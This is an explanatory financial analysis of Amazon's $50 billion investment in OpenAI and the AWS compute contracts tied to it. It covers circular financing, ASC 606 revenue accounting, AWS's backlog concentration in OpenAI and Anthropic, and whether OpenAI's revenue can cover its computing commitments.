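With the slow start, OpenAI's payments pass $50 billion in late 2029 instead of late 2028. The amounts in this schedule are invented, and neither company has published the real schedule.

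The eight years are not a firm limit either. In its report of 30 April, Amazon wrote that the timing of revenue from its long-term contracts depends on customers' usage and its own performance, and that delivery can continue past the original term. It also said that the OpenAI expansion "includes contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", but did not explain these obligations. If Trainium4 came late or ran more slowly than promised, OpenAI might be able to delay or reduce its spending.

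### The charge of circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. Suppose the investor that bought a fifth of the bakery chain for $2 million is a flour mill. On the same day, the chain agrees to buy $5.5 million of flour from the mill over eight years. The mill can report higher sales, and the chain can point to a well-known backer when it next raises money. Investors may value both businesses more highly, although the mill supplied part of the money behind its own sales. If the bread doesn't sell, the mill loses a customer and its stake in the chain loses value.

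The American economist Dean Baker made this criticism of Amazon in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, November 2026), though his example was Anthropic and he did not discuss OpenAI. He argued that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had helped Anthropic pay for the computing power it bought from them, both by supplying cash and by making other investors more willing to put money in. He also objected to how the rising value of Anthropic's shares had increased the two companies' profits. He estimated that these gains made up about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of the year. Amazon's share price was 21 times its reported earnings, but would be close to 40 times its earnings if only operating profits were counted.

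Baker's argument about cash applies to OpenAI too. Amazon's $50 billion equals 36% of what OpenAI has promised AWS. The $18 billion Amazon had invested in Anthropic by June, plus the $15 billion it might still provide, equals 30% of the minimum Anthropic has promised. But the Anthropic money is more closely linked to cloud purchases, because the remaining $15 billion depends on Amazon delivering computing capacity. Amazon paid OpenAI in cash and has published no requirement that OpenAI spend it on AWS, though the undisclosed conditions on commercial agreements could have included one.

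His point about profits does not yet apply to OpenAI, because Amazon had probably recorded no gain on its OpenAI shares by the end of September. It will apply if Amazon records a gain on the November round.

Baker himself wrote that there is nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer. Amazon did not give the $50 billion away, since it received shares at the price that other investors paid in the same round. This is a good reply as long as those investors were independent judges of the price. Many were not. Amazon and Nvidia, which both profit when OpenAI buys computing power, supplied $80 billion of the $122 billion:

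$80 billion ÷ $122 billion = 66%

The investors who paid a higher price in November are better evidence that Amazon did not overpay, although they bought far fewer shares.

AWS also reports revenue only as it delivers computing services, so it cannot record $138 billion of sales just because OpenAI signed contracts. This rules out invented sales, but it does not answer Baker's concern about where the customer's money comes from.

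A stronger reply is that AWS has more demand than it can meet. If another customer would have rented the same computers, funding OpenAI added little to AWS's sales.

### When a share purchase reduces reported revenue

The US revenue standard, ASC 606, covers one form of circular financing, in which a company pays its own customer. The company must normally subtract the payment from its revenue, because the payment works like a discount. If it receives something separate from the customer in return, it subtracts only the amount it paid above fair value.

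Accountants generally take the same approach when a supplier buys a customer's shares. If the flour mill's shares in the bakery chain are worth $2 million, the mill records an investment and reports the full $5.5 million in sales as it delivers the flour. If they are worth only $1.7 million, the mill has overpaid by $300,000 and must subtract that amount from its flour sales over the life of the contract, leaving $5.2 million.

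Without this rule, the mill could overpay for the shares by $300,000 and overcharge for the flour by the same amount. Neither side would gain or lose, but the mill would report higher sales. For the same reason, companies must consider contracts together if they negotiated them as a package with one customer. Amazon and OpenAI announced the share purchase and the cloud expansion on the same day, so Amazon had to consider whether the price of one affected the other.

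Suppose OpenAI's shares had been worth $600 when Amazon agreed to pay $687.69. The excess would have been:

($687.69 − $600) × 72,707,506 shares = $6.4 billion

Amazon would then have had to report $6.4 billion less revenue from OpenAI over the life of the contracts, or 4.6% of the $138 billion. If OpenAI's value instead fell after the purchase, Amazon would write down the shares, and AWS's revenue would stay the same.

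Amazon's April report describes the shares as an equity investment and mentions no reduction in AWS revenue, so Amazon presumably judged that it had paid fair value for them. Outsiders can compare the price Amazon paid per share with what other investors paid, but they cannot check whether AWS charges OpenAI a normal price for computing, because the pricing agreement is not public.

### Whether OpenAI would have bought as much anyway

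OpenAI would probably have bought a similar amount of computing power without Amazon's investment, but less of it from AWS. OpenAI signed the $38 billion contract almost four months before Amazon agreed to buy any shares. The $100 billion expansion is harder to separate from the investment, because the companies announced them together.

OpenAI clearly needed the capacity. In July, The Information put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion, almost five times the AWS total. An investor could therefore influence which supplier OpenAI chose without changing how much it bought. The Trainium order is the part most likely to have depended on the investment, because OpenAI had trained and run its models mainly on Nvidia chips, and moving to another design takes engineering work.

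OpenAI signed another agreement with AWS after Amazon had finished paying under the commitment letter. In its third-quarter results, Amazon listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since its previous results on 30 July. Amazon gave no amount, so the agreement may be small.

### Whether AWS could resell the capacity

AWS could probably find other customers if OpenAI alone bought less. In July, Jassy said that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). He called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

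By October, AWS had sold all its large blocks of capacity for 2026. Jassy said 2027 was "largely sold out", as was "a good chunk" of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). A week later he told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

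These statements come from a chief executive defending very high spending, but AWS's sales support them. Its annual sales rate rose by $15 billion in the third quarter alone, not far below the $17.9 billion a year that OpenAI would spend on average. Some of that growth may have come from OpenAI.

Trainium capacity might be harder to resell than Nvidia capacity, because more software already works on Nvidia chips. But customers paid more for short-term use of older Trainium chips in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, according to 鲍. Amazon has also released software that lets developers run code written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, on Trainium without rewriting it. It plans to sell the chips outside AWS from the end of 2027, which would give it another way to sell surplus chips.

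However, a few customers may account for most of the demand. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) put commitments for Trainium at more than $225 billion in April and described Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed. OpenAI's $100 billion expansion and Anthropic's contract of a similar size could make up nearly all of that total, if it includes both deals and they are mostly for Trainium.

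The shortage therefore protects AWS best if only OpenAI runs into trouble. If businesses everywhere spent less on AI, OpenAI and the customers that might replace it would all need less capacity.

### How much of the backlog depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

AWS's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but AWS has not yet delivered. It was $244 billion at the end of 2025, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. The latest figure, which relates mainly to AWS, is $578 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026).

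| End of | Backlog | Increase over the quarter | Largest known new contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $244 billion | | |
| March 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | OpenAI, $100 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | None of similar size |

Converge Digest (2026) noted that the March backlog figure did not include Anthropic's new contract, so that contract should have entered the backlog in the second quarter. In each of the first two quarters, one AI developer's contract equaled about 83% of the increase in the backlog. AWS also reduced the backlog in those months by delivering some older commitments, so its new contracts were worth more in total than the increases.

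Anthropic's minimum comes from its amended IPO filing. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Adding OpenAI's two contracts gives the two developers' share of the September backlog:

($138 billion + $110 billion) ÷ $578 billion = 43%

This counts both commitments in full, although OpenAI and Anthropic have already used some of the services. If they had spent evenly since their contracts began, about $238 billion would remain, or 41%. OpenAI's new agreement could raise the share again, depending on its size.

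On the same basis, the two developers' full commitments equaled half of the June backlog. The share fell because the backlog grew by $82 billion in the third quarter and no other contract of that size became public. Amazon can fairly say that its backlog is becoming more diverse, but the two developers, in which it owns shares, still account for about two-fifths of it.

Microsoft's backlog depends on OpenAI even more than AWS's does. Microsoft's commercial backlog grew by 84% in a year to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI, according to Tunguz, so OpenAI made up at least 32% of the total. OpenAI's share of the AWS backlog is at most 24%, not counting the agreement of unknown size.

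As far as the public documents show, Anthropic's part of the AWS backlog is better protected than OpenAI's. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. Sean pointed out that even this money becomes revenue only as Amazon delivers the capacity. OpenAI has not published equivalent terms, so it is unclear what it would owe if it used less than $138 billion of services.

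### Whether OpenAI can pay from its revenue

OpenAI's current revenue is enough to cover its AWS contracts, but probably not all its computing commitments together. The table compares three annual revenue figures, October's $50 billion and two higher ones, with the average AWS bill and the 2029 bill in the slow-start example.

| OpenAI's annual revenue | Average AWS bill, $17.9 billion | 2029 bill with a slow start, $22.4 billion |
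|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (October 2026) | 36% | 45% |
| $100 billion | 18% | 22% |
| $150 billion | 12% | 15% |

If OpenAI's revenue grew by 40% a year, it would reach about $137 billion by October 2029, and the $22.4 billion AWS bill would be 16% of it. If revenue did not grow, the bill would be almost half of it, and OpenAI would still have to pay its staff, its other suppliers and Microsoft's share.

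The other suppliers are the larger problem. Suppose OpenAI had to pay its $665 billion of commitments evenly over eight years:

$665 billion ÷ 8 years = $83 billion a year

That is 1.7 times its October revenue. OpenAI has not published the payment timetable, and many of the payments may come late in the contracts, as they probably will at AWS. At 40% growth, revenue would reach $83 billion a year in about 18 months, but all of it would go on chips and data centres. OpenAI must therefore grow much more than that, raise more money from investors or lenders, or persuade its suppliers to accept less.

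Anthropic is in a stronger position, though its commitments are also very large. It had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to Sean. Its minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, about 16% of annualized revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion in the quarter, 58% of its revenue. It owes $69.8 billion under all its computing contracts in the 12 months from October, slightly more than its annualized revenue, but it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO.

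OpenAI will probably depend on investors' money for several years. In the slow-start example, Amazon's $50 billion would cover every AWS bill until late 2029. But OpenAI can spend the money on anything, so it may already have gone to staff or other suppliers. In that case, later investors or OpenAI's customers will have to pay for the computing power it has ordered from AWS.
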